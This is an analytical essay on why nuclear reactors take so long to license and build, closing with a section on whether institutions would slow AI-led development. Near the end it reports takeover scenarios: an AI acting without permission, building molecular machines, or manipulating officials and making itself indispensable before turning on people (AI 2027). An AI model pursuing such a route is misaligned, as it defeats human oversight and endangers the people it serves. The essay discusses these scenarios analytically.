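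France and South Korea each had several advantages at once, which makes it hard to separate their effects. In France, one state utility, EDF, bought reactors from one vendor, Framatome, and did its own architect-engineering. South Korea also had a single state utility, settled on a standard design under a program launched in 1984, and built one unit after another. American utilities, by contrast, chose among four vendors and about 20 architect-engineers.

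The evidence is strongest for standard designs. Benson estimated that reactors of a standard design took about 10 percent less time than custom-built ones. The estimate compares reactors within the same country, so it doesn't simply reflect how quickly France and South Korea built. Ten percent of 11 years is about 13 months, a useful saving but far smaller than the American slowdown.

Repeating a design seems to help most when the same people do it. Benson cites a study of France and the United States by Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel, which found that costs fell by about 10 percent with each doubling of experience when the same architect-engineer built the same model. Benson's own data show no clear gain in speed from experience with a broader "family" of related reactors. That may be why the large American program produced so little learning. General Electric and its licensees built 99 boiling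 water reactors worldwide, but they kept changing the reactor, its size and the containment around it.

Changing to a new design also slowed countries that had built quickly. French costs rose mainly when EDF moved to more complex models, according to Pielke. South Korea's larger APR-1400 reactors took about 20 months longer to build than the ones before them, partly because of a 2012 scandal over false certificates for parts.

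A single utility was neither necessary nor sufficient for fast construction. Japan had several utilities and built faster than France, while French construction slowed after 1980 under the same state utility. Benson found that countries with many utilities were less likely to use standard designs, so a single utility may matter mainly because it makes standardization easier. Japan achieved some standardization through national policy.

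Nobody has cleanly measured the effect of steady orders. The nearest evidence comes from a worldwide study by Csereklyei and colleagues, which Benson reviews. They found shorter construction times where people expected faster economic growth and when oil prices were higher. This makes sense because a utility that needs electricity soon has a reason to hurry. The United States was an exception after the 1973 oil shock, when many utilities postponed their plants.

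### Testing the effect of central government

Benson mainly asked whether countries with strong regional and local governments build more slowly. A reactor's risks fall mostly on people who live nearby, while its benefits are spread across the country. A local government gives those people an existing way to organize, so the more power it has, the more it can delay a plant.

To test this, Benson assembled data on every commercial reactor in the world that had begun construction by April 2021, and analyzed construction times for the completed ones. Benson measured decentralization with an index of how much regional governments can decide for themselves. On average, reactors in federal countries took 18 months longer to build than those in unitary countries, but federal countries might have chosen designs that were harder to build.

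Benson therefore estimated how long each reactor should have taken given its size, cooling system and other technical features. These expected times were no longer in decentralized countries. The next step was a regression of the form

ln(actual time) = effect of decentralization + effect of expected time + effects of other conditions,

where the other conditions included national income, democracy, ownership, nuclear accidents and changes of regime. An increase of one standard deviation in decentralization was associated with about 9.5 percent more construction time, or eight months for a typical 1,000-megawatt reactor.

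The association disappeared when Benson compared only reactors of the same model. Decentralized countries may have built models with time-consuming safety features that the data don't record. The test may also have been too weak, because most models were built in only one country or a few similar ones.

Even taken at face value, the estimate explains little of the gap between the United States and Japan. The US decentralization score is about 1.5 standard deviations above Japan's. Raising 1.095 to the power 1.5 gives 1.15, so American levels of decentralization would have lengthened Japan's average construction time from 56 months to about 65. India also counts against the theory, because it is a federal country but became much faster at building its own heavy-water reactors.

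Benson found that East Asian countries lost much less time than others when building large and complex reactors, but the study does not establish why.

### Whether rising costs are inherent

Researchers also dispute what the foreign record shows about cost. The seven-country study by Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus covered 58 percent of reactors built worldwide. The Breakthrough Institute, where two of the three worked, summarized their conclusion as "no inherent cost escalation trend associated with nuclear technology". Costs rose much less in several countries than in the United States, and in South Korea they fell. Pielke, using the same data, puts the South Korean cost at about $3,500 per kilowatt for the first reactor, begun in 1972, and $1,690 for two begun in 1997.

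Koomey, Hultman and Grubler objected in *A reply to Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* that overnight costs leave out interest, and so miss much of the harm done by delay. If builders spend the money evenly over construction and interest is 5 percent a year after inflation, interest adds about 14 percent to the cost of a plant that takes five years to build and about 30 percent to one that takes ten, even when the two have the same overnight cost.

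Koomey and colleagues also questioned the data. They argued that the official audit behind the French figures arbitrarily left out €10 billion of construction-related costs and reduced EDF's reported interest from €23 billion to €13 billion. South Korea's figures came from its nuclear utility, and no independent auditor had checked them. This matters because South Korea was the only one of the seven countries where they saw costs falling in the modern era. The declines elsewhere involved early reactors that they considered too small or unusual to be a guide to later ones.

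Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues made similar criticisms in *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*. They noted that the original paper's count of South Korean reactors varied from 24 to 28, and suspected that some of its costs were estimates for unfinished plants. In their own sample of 180 reactors, more than 97 percent had gone over budget.

In *Apples and oranges*, Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017) replied that their critics had confused cost increases from one plant to the next with plants costing more than their builders predicted. A country could have overruns on every plant while its actual costs stayed level. They also defended leaving out interest, arguing that interest rates and financing arrangements differ so much between countries and decades that including them would hide any trend in the cost of construction itself.

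Both sides have a point because they measure different things. Overnight cost, which excludes interest, better shows whether reactors came to need more labor and materials, but a utility deciding whether to build one has to pay the interest too. The Breakthrough Institute has put the cost data online, which resolves an early complaint about secrecy, but the data have not been independently audited.

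Construction times are more reliable evidence than costs, because the dates when a reactor's construction began and when it started operating are easier to check than a utility's accounts. Koomey and colleagues are right that most programs slowed down. But Japan built at about the same speed for decades, so long and lengthening construction times are not inherent to nuclear power.

### One-step licensing and Vogtle

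The United States tried to fix some of these problems in 1989 with new licensing rules, known as Part 52. A vendor can ask the NRC to certify a standard design, and a utility can get a site approved before choosing a reactor. The utility then applies for a combined license, which covers construction and operation. The license lists inspections and tests that the finished plant must pass. Before the utility loads fuel, the NRC checks that the plant has passed them, and opponents can get a hearing only on whether it has.

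Part 52 was supposed to settle safety questions before crews poured concrete and to prevent a second full licensing dispute over a finished plant. Its main test was at Vogtle in Georgia, where the owners added two Westinghouse AP1000 reactors to the existing two. The NRC issued the combined licenses in February 2012.

| | Vogtle 3 | Vogtle 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First concrete for the reactor | March 2013 | November 2013 |
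| Planned commercial operation | April 2016 | April 2017 |
| Actual commercial operation | July 2023 | April 2024 |
| Slippage | 87 months | 84 months |
| First concrete to operation | 124 months | 125 months |

Both reactors took more than ten years, about as long as many plants of the 1970s, and together they cost roughly $35 billion. Pielke cites a 2024 Department of Energy report that traced the overruns to four problems:

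- Crews had to redo a great deal of work, with 40 to 80 percent of some components failing their tests.
- Suppliers delivered prefabricated modules late or incomplete.
- Engineers had not finished enough of the detailed design when construction began.
- Many workers and managers were inexperienced, because the country had built almost no reactors for 30 years.

None of these is a licensing delay, though regulation did add some time. In 2012, NRC inspectors found that steel reinforcement for Vogtle 3's foundation did not match the certified design, and the owners needed a license amendment before crews could pour the concrete. This is a weakness of Part 52, because certification settles the features that matter for safety but doesn't supply all the drawings that crews need. If engineers are still working out details during construction, they may have to ask permission to depart from a design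 the NRC has already approved.

China's experience with the same reactor suggests that American institutions were not the main problem. The first AP1000, at Sanmen, took 113 months to build, from April 2009 to September 2018, although China usually builds quickly. Vogtle 3 took only 11 months longer. The two projects shared a new design and some of the same suppliers, and being among the first of their kind slowed both.

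According to the Department of Energy report, work on Vogtle 4 went more efficiently than work on Vogtle 3 and cost less. But Vogtle 4 took just as long from first concrete to operation.

### New laws, orders and rules

Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024. It lowered the fees that developers of advanced reactors pay for NRC reviews and required the agency to make efficiency part of its mission. President Trump went further on May 23, 2025, signing four executive orders on nuclear power. One of them, Executive Order 14300, directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations and to decide within 18 months on applications for new reactors and within 12 months on applications to keep existing reactors running.

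The same order also directed the NRC to set "stringent thresholds" for requiring design changes once construction is under way. For plants like those of the 1970s, this could save more time than any permit deadline, because late changes can cause rework and delay. But the thresholds could also keep the NRC from responding to a discovery like the fault near Diablo Canyon.

By late 2026, the NRC was well into rewriting its reactor regulations. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, described a 553-page proposal as possibly the agency's most consequential licensing reform in a generation. In October, the NRC finished its first major change to those regulations under the order, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026).

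That October rule concerns reactors authorized by the Department of Energy or the Department of War, which can approve demonstration reactors without an NRC license. A company that later wants to sell the same design commercially can now use the earlier authorization and test results as evidence in its NRC application. The executive order said the NRC should not revisit risks the other departments had already addressed. The final rule, as the NRC explains it, still requires the company to show how the earlier evidence satisfies NRC requirements and to account for any differences in design, site or hazards.

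### Permits issued and plants begun

NRC reviews have become faster. The NRC says it has cut its estimates for licensing work by about 40 percent in time and 35 percent in staff hours. It renewed one plant's license within its new 12-month limit, down from the previous 18-month schedule, according to TMIA's *NRC Completes Fastest-Ever Reactor License Renewal, Extending Operations To 2050*.

The NRC also approved three notable new power plants in 2026.

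| Plant | Application | Construction permit | Review time given by the NRC | State of the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kemmerer 1, Wyoming | March 2024 | March 2026 | 18 months | Non-nuclear work began in June 2024; completion expected in 2030 |
| Clinch River, Tennessee | May 2025 | September 2026 | 14 months | No construction date announced |
| Long Mott, Texas | March 2025 | November 2026 | 18 months | Owner has not decided whether to build |

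The three plants' permits took 24, 16 and 20 months from application. The NRC reports shorter times because it counts from when it accepts an application, and for Kemmerer it counted only to the end of the staff's review, three months before the permit was issued. The reviews still finished ahead of the NRC's own schedules, but they are less remarkable by historical standards. In the 1970s, the agency aimed to issue permits about 20 months after accepting an application, and permits issued in 1967 had taken an average of 10 months.

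The permits have not yet produced faster plants. The NRC planned a 27-month review for Kemmerer and finished nine months early, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues construction permit for first Natrium plant*. But the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit* reports that the whole project is three years behind its original target. TerraPower, the developer, had earlier said the project would be delayed by at least two years because the reactor's special fuel had no supplier outside Russia. If the plant opens in 2030 as planned, it will have taken about six years from the start of site work.

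Money is the more immediate obstacle at the other two. The Tennessee Valley Authority, which owns the Clinch River site, was still negotiating with partners over how to share the costs, according to World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026). At Long Mott, the chemical company Dow expects to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027. World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) reports that Dow must also finish the design before building, and that the plant could start up in the early 2030s.

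All three projects use the old two-step process rather than Part 52, so each will need a separate operating license. The two-step process lets a developer get a construction permit before finishing the design, which is useful for a new type of reactor. But new safety questions could come up after the developer has spent most of the money, a problem utilities complained about in the 1980s. Dow's plan to finish the design first should reduce that risk, though it delays the start of construction.

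The new designs could avoid some institutional delays. Long Mott's developer, X-energy, expects its reactor to need an emergency planning zone of 400 meters, compared with 10 miles for a conventional plant. With a zone that small, Shoreham would not have needed a plan to evacuate much of eastern Long Island.

### Safety objections and replies

Critics say the NRC is meeting its deadlines by putting off hard questions. When its staff finished their review of Kemmerer, the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that they had left serious safety issues for the operating license review, when it might be too late to correct them. It also objected that the plant lacks a conventional containment building. In a statement from the NRC (2026), Chairman Ho Nieh called the decision the product of "a rigorous and independent safety review". Developers of reactors without a conventional containment building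 argue that they can contain radioactive material in other ways. At Long Mott, for example, a coating around each fuel particle is meant to hold in radioactive material even at very high temperatures.

The objection about timing is stronger, given what happened in the 1970s. A permit does not commit the NRC to let a plant run, so the public is protected if the agency is willing to refuse an operating license or require expensive changes, but doing either will delay the plant.

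The reforms also raise a question about the NRC's independence. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* reports that the executive order directs the NRC to refocus on encouraging nuclear development. The Department of Energy, whose authorizations the NRC may now draw on, is also helping to fund Kemmerer and Long Mott. The NRC says it will still evaluate each commercial plant itself.

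The NRC is also narrowing the work of its outside experts. In November 2026, it announced that the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards would concentrate on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the change. The narrower role should save time on familiar designs, but familiar equipment can also contribute to accidents. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the core partly melted.

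None of the three plants is running, so it is too early to judge from experience whether the faster reviews are missing anything. Benson found that American plants with longer operating license reviews later reported fewer minor incidents, which is a reason for caution but doesn't prove that faster reviews miss problems.

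## Whether institutional delay would slow AI-led development

Licensing took about a quarter of the time needed to license and build a US reactor in the 1970s. If AI systems made every other step much faster, licensing could take most of the total time. AI-led development means research, design and production done mainly by AI systems, with people in a minor role. Some writers expect governments, courts and regulators to slow it considerably. Others expect AI developers, or the AI systems themselves, to find ways around these institutions.

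### If only the building gets faster

In the CBO study, Ehrlich put licensing at an average of 31 months and construction at about 90. Together that makes 121 months. (The two figures come from different groups of reactors and leave out at least a year of planning.) If licensing takes as long as before but builders work s times as fast, then

total months = 31 + 90/s.

| Building speed | Licensing (months) | Construction (months) | Total (months) | Licensing share |
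|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the 1970s | 31 | 90 | 121 | 26% |
| Twice as fast | 31 | 45 | 76 | 41% |
| 10 times as fast | 31 | 9 | 40 | 78% |
| 100 times as fast | 31 | 0.9 | 32 | 97% |

Abolishing the 31 months of licensing would have left 90 months of construction, or nine if construction were ten times as fast. Licensing would take longer than construction once construction was about three times as fast. If licensing still took 31 months, the project would take at least that long however fast construction became, so it could be at most about four times as fast overall.

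*The Department of Energy's Nuclear Powerplant Siting and Licensing Bill* (1978), by Congress's auditors at GAO, divides the time differently but leads to a similar result. It attributes four years to NRC licensing and more than six to construction. If construction were ten times as fast, licensing would take up about 87 percent of the total.

Construction also includes waits that faster crews could not shorten. The CBO counted an average of about 5 months of institutional delay and 12 months of economic delay per reactor. If those 17 months are part of the 90 months of construction and stay the same, the other 73 shrink to about 7, and the project takes 55 months. Institutions then account for 36 of those months, or 65 percent, and economic delay for 22 percent. Economic delay might shrink too, since a utility that can build a plant in nine months doesn't need to forecast demand a decade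 ahead.

Faster construction would reduce rework much more than waiting. In the earlier example, rule changes that added 0.3 months of work per month on site stretched a 60-month project to 86 months. If crews work ten times as fast, the same plant takes 60/(10 − 0.3), or 6.2 months, of which rule changes account for about six days. But rework shrinks this much only if crews can make the changes immediately. Faster crews would have waited just as long for the license amendment at Vogtle 3.

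Faster construction would also make licensing reform more valuable. Ehrlich described a "full push" option, under which the Department of Energy would license reactors in one step, the NRC would deal only with radiation, and the public would no longer take part. This would have cut licensing by 18 months. That shortens the project by 15 percent if construction takes 90 months but by 45 percent if it takes nine, so developers would have a much stronger reason to lobby for the reform.

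### Why institutions might hold AI back

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the slower work of turning those methods into products and getting people to use them. They say their argument holds no matter how fast the methods improve.

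Their best evidence comes from fields where mistakes can do serious harm. They examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. More complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. For example, the health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its predictions could depend on a doctor having already suspected the condition.

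Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that AI systems often have to learn from the real world, where experiments are slow. The program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because developers could expand road tests only as far as safety allowed. Regulators enforce some of these limits, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does for medical devices.

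Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's other evidence has less to do with regulation. After the first central power station opened, it took nearly 40 years for electricity to raise productivity much, because factory owners had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their workers. AI systems that can plan a factory might do this much faster, but they could do less about a county that refuses to cooperate, as Suffolk County did at Shoreham. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens thinks Narayanan and Kapoor understate AI's impact but counts the slow spread of AI in safety-critical fields among their good points.

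Governments could also reserve certain tasks for people, for instance by barring AI from working unsupervised in courtrooms or hospitals. Erdil and Besiroglu, in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), use a simple economic model to estimate how much such bottlenecks matter. If AI can do a practically unlimited amount of every task except a fraction f, output rises by a factor of

f^((1 − ρ)/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

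Here σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. A low σ means that a shortage in one task holds back everything else. People and equipment freed from the automated tasks move to the remaining ones. The table applies the formula to two values of f and two of σ.

| Tasks AI cannot do | σ = 1/2 | σ = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | Output rises 100-fold | 32-fold |
| 25 percent | 16-fold | 8-fold |

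Legal limits on AI could therefore remove most of the potential gain and still leave a very large one. Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as 30 percent a year, a rate at which output would rise 8-fold in about 8 years and 100-fold in about 18. Delays of a decade, like those at many reactors, could keep average growth below that rate for an 8-fold rise but not for a 100-fold rise. Growth could still become explosive near the end, because automating the last few tasks removes the last bottlenecks. The model also overstates the gains if computing power is scarce. For example, if AI can supply only ten times as much of each task as people did, output can rise at most tenfold.

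Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that regulating AI may delay its economic effects but is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control more than nuclear power regulation, because AI offers governments enormous wealth and possibly a decisive military advantage. Arms control has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but hasn't stopped it. A utility that gave up on a reactor in the 1970s could usually burn coal instead, so the country lost much less by delaying reactors than it would by delaying AI.

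An accident could change that calculation, at least for a while. The licensing pause of up to 11 months after Three Mile Island added little to construction times of 11 years, but the same pause would more than double a construction time of nine months. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that large, visible failures of AI systems could frighten governments into acting. In the scenario *AI 2027*, for example, a whistleblower reveals that a company's most advanced AI may be working against its owners, Congress issues subpoenas, and the government sets up an oversight committee. In one version, the committee then votes 6 to 4 to keep using the AI because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. The scenario is fiction, but it shows how an accident could bring much more oversight without much delay.

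### Making approvals faster

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, accepts that institutions can block useful technologies and gives nuclear power as an example. But in *Machines of Loving Grace* he predicts that powerful AI will at first depend heavily on things such as experiments and legal approvals, and then increasingly find ways around them. He expects 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a reply on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, agrees with much of this but predicts slower progress, on the view that current institutions and laws are more restrictive than Amodei thinks.

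Amodei argues that better products get approved faster. Many drug trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need thousands of patients to detect any benefit. The mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months. Amodei thinks two months would have been enough.

This argument is weaker for reactors, because the NRC is mainly concerned with rare accidents. A trial can show within months that a vaccine prevents illness, but a reactor can run well for years with a serious flaw in its emergency systems. AI could help by finding such flaws in the design, though the regulator would still need a way to check the analysis.

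AI companies are already trying to speed up the paperwork. In July 2025, Idaho National Laboratory announced that it would use Microsoft's AI tools to compile the engineering and safety reports for nuclear permit and license applications, with people checking the results. This could shorten the preparation of an application. At Diablo Canyon, Pacific Gas and Electric has adopted a tool from the start-up Atomic Canyon that mainly helps staff find information in the plant's huge collection of technical documents.

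Faster drafting would mostly save time before the 31 months begin, because a utility writes most of its application during planning. During the review, AI could help most with answering the NRC's questions, where better answers could save months. But an AI tool can't shorten a legal notice period or make a state approve an emergency plan, and the NRC's reviewers would also have to work faster to keep up with applicants.

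The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argued in 2025 that a safety report is valuable partly because engineers have to think through the plant's hazards to write it. It also warned that language models can introduce errors that are hard to spot. Such an error could delay a plant, as the mistaken diagram did at Diablo Canyon. AI that quickly produces plausible documents could make these mistakes more common, though AI could also catch them by comparing every calculation with the drawings.

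Governments could also simplify the approvals themselves. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends removing bureaucratic obstacles in advance, so that people can apply very capable AI to other problems when it arrives. Deciding which obstacles to remove is difficult. Approving standard designs and sites ahead of time would shorten the wait without weakening the review, but ending public participation, as under the "full push" option, could also remove valid warnings.

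### Waiving the rules

A government that feels threatened may decide not to wait for approvals. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the United States and China create special economic zones for AI-run factories, where "red tape is waived". By the end of 2028, the zones are producing a million robots a month. New medicines still move slowly through the FDA, so the rivalry between the two countries speeds up military and industrial production much more than medicine.

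A real example is the B Reactor at Hanford, Washington, which the US government built during the Second World War to make plutonium for atomic bombs.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1942 | Physicists in Chicago achieve the first controlled chain reaction. |
| January 1943 | The Army chooses the Hanford site. |
| August – October 1943 | Crews start on the cooling system and then on the reactor itself. |
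| September 13, 1944 | Workers begin loading fuel. |
| September 26, 1944 | The reactor achieves its first chain reaction. |
| February 1945 | The reactor reaches full power. |

Crews built the reactor in about a year, and the project took 20 months from the choice of site to the first chain reaction. No regulator had to approve the design, and the Army forced about 1,500 people to leave the area. Workers could not have known exactly what they were building, so they could not have objected to it at a public hearing.

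The lack of licensing explains only part of this speed. The B Reactor was much simpler than a power plant. It produced 250 megawatts of heat, less than a tenth as much as a large reactor of the 1970s, and had no turbine or containment building. Water from the Columbia River cooled it, passing through the core once before returning to the river. The government also gave the project almost unlimited priority, and about 45,000 people worked at Hanford at the peak of construction.

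Engineers at DuPont, the chemical company that built the reactor, still took precautions that no regulator had required. They added room for about 500 more fuel tubes than the physicists had asked for. Within a day of starting, the reactor shut itself down because xenon, a by-product of the chain reaction, was absorbing too many neutrons. Operators overcame this by putting fuel in the extra tubes, without which the project might have lost months. But speed also left lasting problems. Plutonium production at Hanford created enormous amounts of radioactive waste, which the government is still cleaning up more than 80 years later.

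So a government can suspend almost every institutional delay when it badly wants something. But rivalry alone may not be enough to make it do so. The United States was competing with the Soviet Union throughout the 1970s, and the 1973 oil embargo gave it another reason to build reactors, yet civilian plants kept taking longer to build. President Trump's 2025 orders on nuclear power are also much milder than wartime practice, because they set deadlines for the NRC's reviews but don't abolish the reviews.

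The response to the COVID-19 pandemic supports both sides. Amodei cites the speed of vaccine approval. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, cited the FDA's slowness and the failure to build more vaccine factories as evidence that institutions carry on much as usual even in a crisis. Both descriptions can be accurate, because regulators approved the vaccines much faster than normal but may still have taken longer than the science required.

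### Going elsewhere

Developers could also move to places with fewer rules. Amodei suggests that AI could help create new jurisdictions where clinical trials involve less bureaucracy. This could speed up research, but a company that tests a drug abroad still needs approval in its home country before it can sell the drug at home.

Erdil and Besiroglu argue that countries have trouble containing valuable technologies. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted exports of machinery. People smuggled out machines, blueprints and workers anyway, and the government eventually repealed the bans. This is good evidence that other countries will obtain a technology they badly want. It is weaker evidence on whether a country can slow the technology's use at home, because England wasn't trying to do that.

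A power plant is much harder to move than the factories and data centers that need its electricity, because it has to connect to the grid its customers use. Factories and data centers still require land, workers and local consent. Even a government eager to build may face local opposition, as Japan's many failed attempts to site reactors show.

Another option is to choose a technology that needs fewer approvals. Zimmer's owners did this by converting the plant to coal, but the conversion took about seven years, so switching after construction has started can be slow. Switching would be easier for an AI developer that is still comparing designs. Amodei also expects AI to find laboratory methods that replace some animal experiments and make human trials shorter or less necessary. The same rules would then apply to less of the work.

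This option works only if there is an acceptable substitute. A company can generate electricity without a reactor, but a company developing a new drug eventually has to give it to people. Regulators may also extend their rules to the substitute once it becomes common or causes an accident.

### AI acting without permission

Yudkowsky expects institutions to be slow but thinks their slowness won't protect anyone. In debates in 2021, he predicted that the world economy would stay close to its usual trend until a very powerful AI suddenly acted on its own, for instance by building molecular machines. Such an AI would not need a permit, a customer or a change in the law. Kokotajlo similarly argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that AI could take over before economic growth accelerates.

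*AI 2027* describes a less sudden version. Its AI mostly follows the rules and gains power by giving officials excellent advice, lobbying for what it wants and making itself indispensable. By the time it turns on people, they have willingly given it factories and weapons. Institutions don't slow it down much because it has persuaded the people who run them.

These scenarios depend on AI systems that want to escape human control and are able to. Amodei writes that an AI with the right values would not want to break laws or harm people, so it would accept legal limits that a misaligned AI might ignore. If he is right, institutional delay would slow the beneficial uses of AI more than the dangerous ones.

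In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that an attacker can cause harm without the slow organizational changes that a business needs to make. But they argue that physical attacks still involve difficult steps. Someone making a biological weapon needs materials, specialized equipment and practical skills. An AI would face similar obstacles unless it had people or robots to help it. Governments can strengthen controls on those steps, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, whether or not they regulate AI.

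### How far reactors resemble other technologies

Reactors are unusually easy to delay. They cost billions of dollars, and their owners can't hide them or move them to another country. They also use a fuel that governments control closely. Regulators can refuse permission at two clear points, before construction and before operation.

Software has few of these features. A company can copy a program at almost no cost and release it worldwide in a day, usually without needing a license. Narayanan and Kapoor note that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium, and that rivals can match the most advanced systems within months. They also note that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials eventually rolled back the restrictions.

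Training the most advanced AI models is somewhat more like building a reactor, because it takes huge numbers of specialized chips. Erdil and Besiroglu think governments could enforce limits on very large training runs for some time, but the limits would weaken as developers learned to get the same results with less computing. They cite estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition halves every 9 to 16 months. At that rate, it falls to a tenth in two and a half to four and a half years. A reactor's construction permit took 31 months in the 1970s, which is close to the faster figure, so a computing limit could be badly out of date by the end of a review that long.

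Uses of AI can be much easier to regulate than the software itself. Many medical devices need approval before a hospital can use them, and an airline can't install an AI pilot without its regulator noticing. Narayanan and Kapoor report that aviation regulators have held AI to existing safety standards, and that the self-driving car company Cruise fell behind its rival Waymo largely because it lost its license. Their essay doesn't cover military AI, where governments have the strongest reasons to waive rules.

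Institutional delay would therefore probably affect AI-led development very unevenly. It seems most likely to slow new drugs, power plants and other products that can injure people or need a particular piece of land. It is least likely to slow software research, and weapons programs could escape much of it during a serious conflict. Delay may also vary within a single project. AI systems might design a reactor in a week, using software that needs no regulatory approval, and the owner might then wait 18 months for permission to build it.

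### Evidence that would favor each side

The most useful evidence would be dated records of individual projects, showing how long people and machines worked and how long they waited for approvals, court rulings or votes. If AI-led projects spend a growing share of their time waiting, and finished designs accumulate while regulators review them, institutions are slowing development. Long pauses in licensing after AI accidents would also be evidence of this, especially if rival countries paused too.

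If AI-led development bypassed institutional delay, review times would fall roughly as fast as design and construction times, without a rise in serious errors. Governments would exempt whole areas or industries from ordinary rules, or companies would move projects abroad and finish them sooner. Investment might also shift toward products that need no license. Permits alone are weak evidence of bypass, because an owner may still lack the money to build, as at Clinch River and Long Mott.

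Economic growth is a poor test of the more extreme claims. Narayanan and Kapoor predict slow growth for the near future, but Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo also think growth could stay ordinary until shortly before an AI takeover. How AI systems behave when they lack permission would be better evidence. If capable systems reliably stop and ask, even when they could finish a task by breaking a rule, they are less likely to get around institutions by acting without permission.
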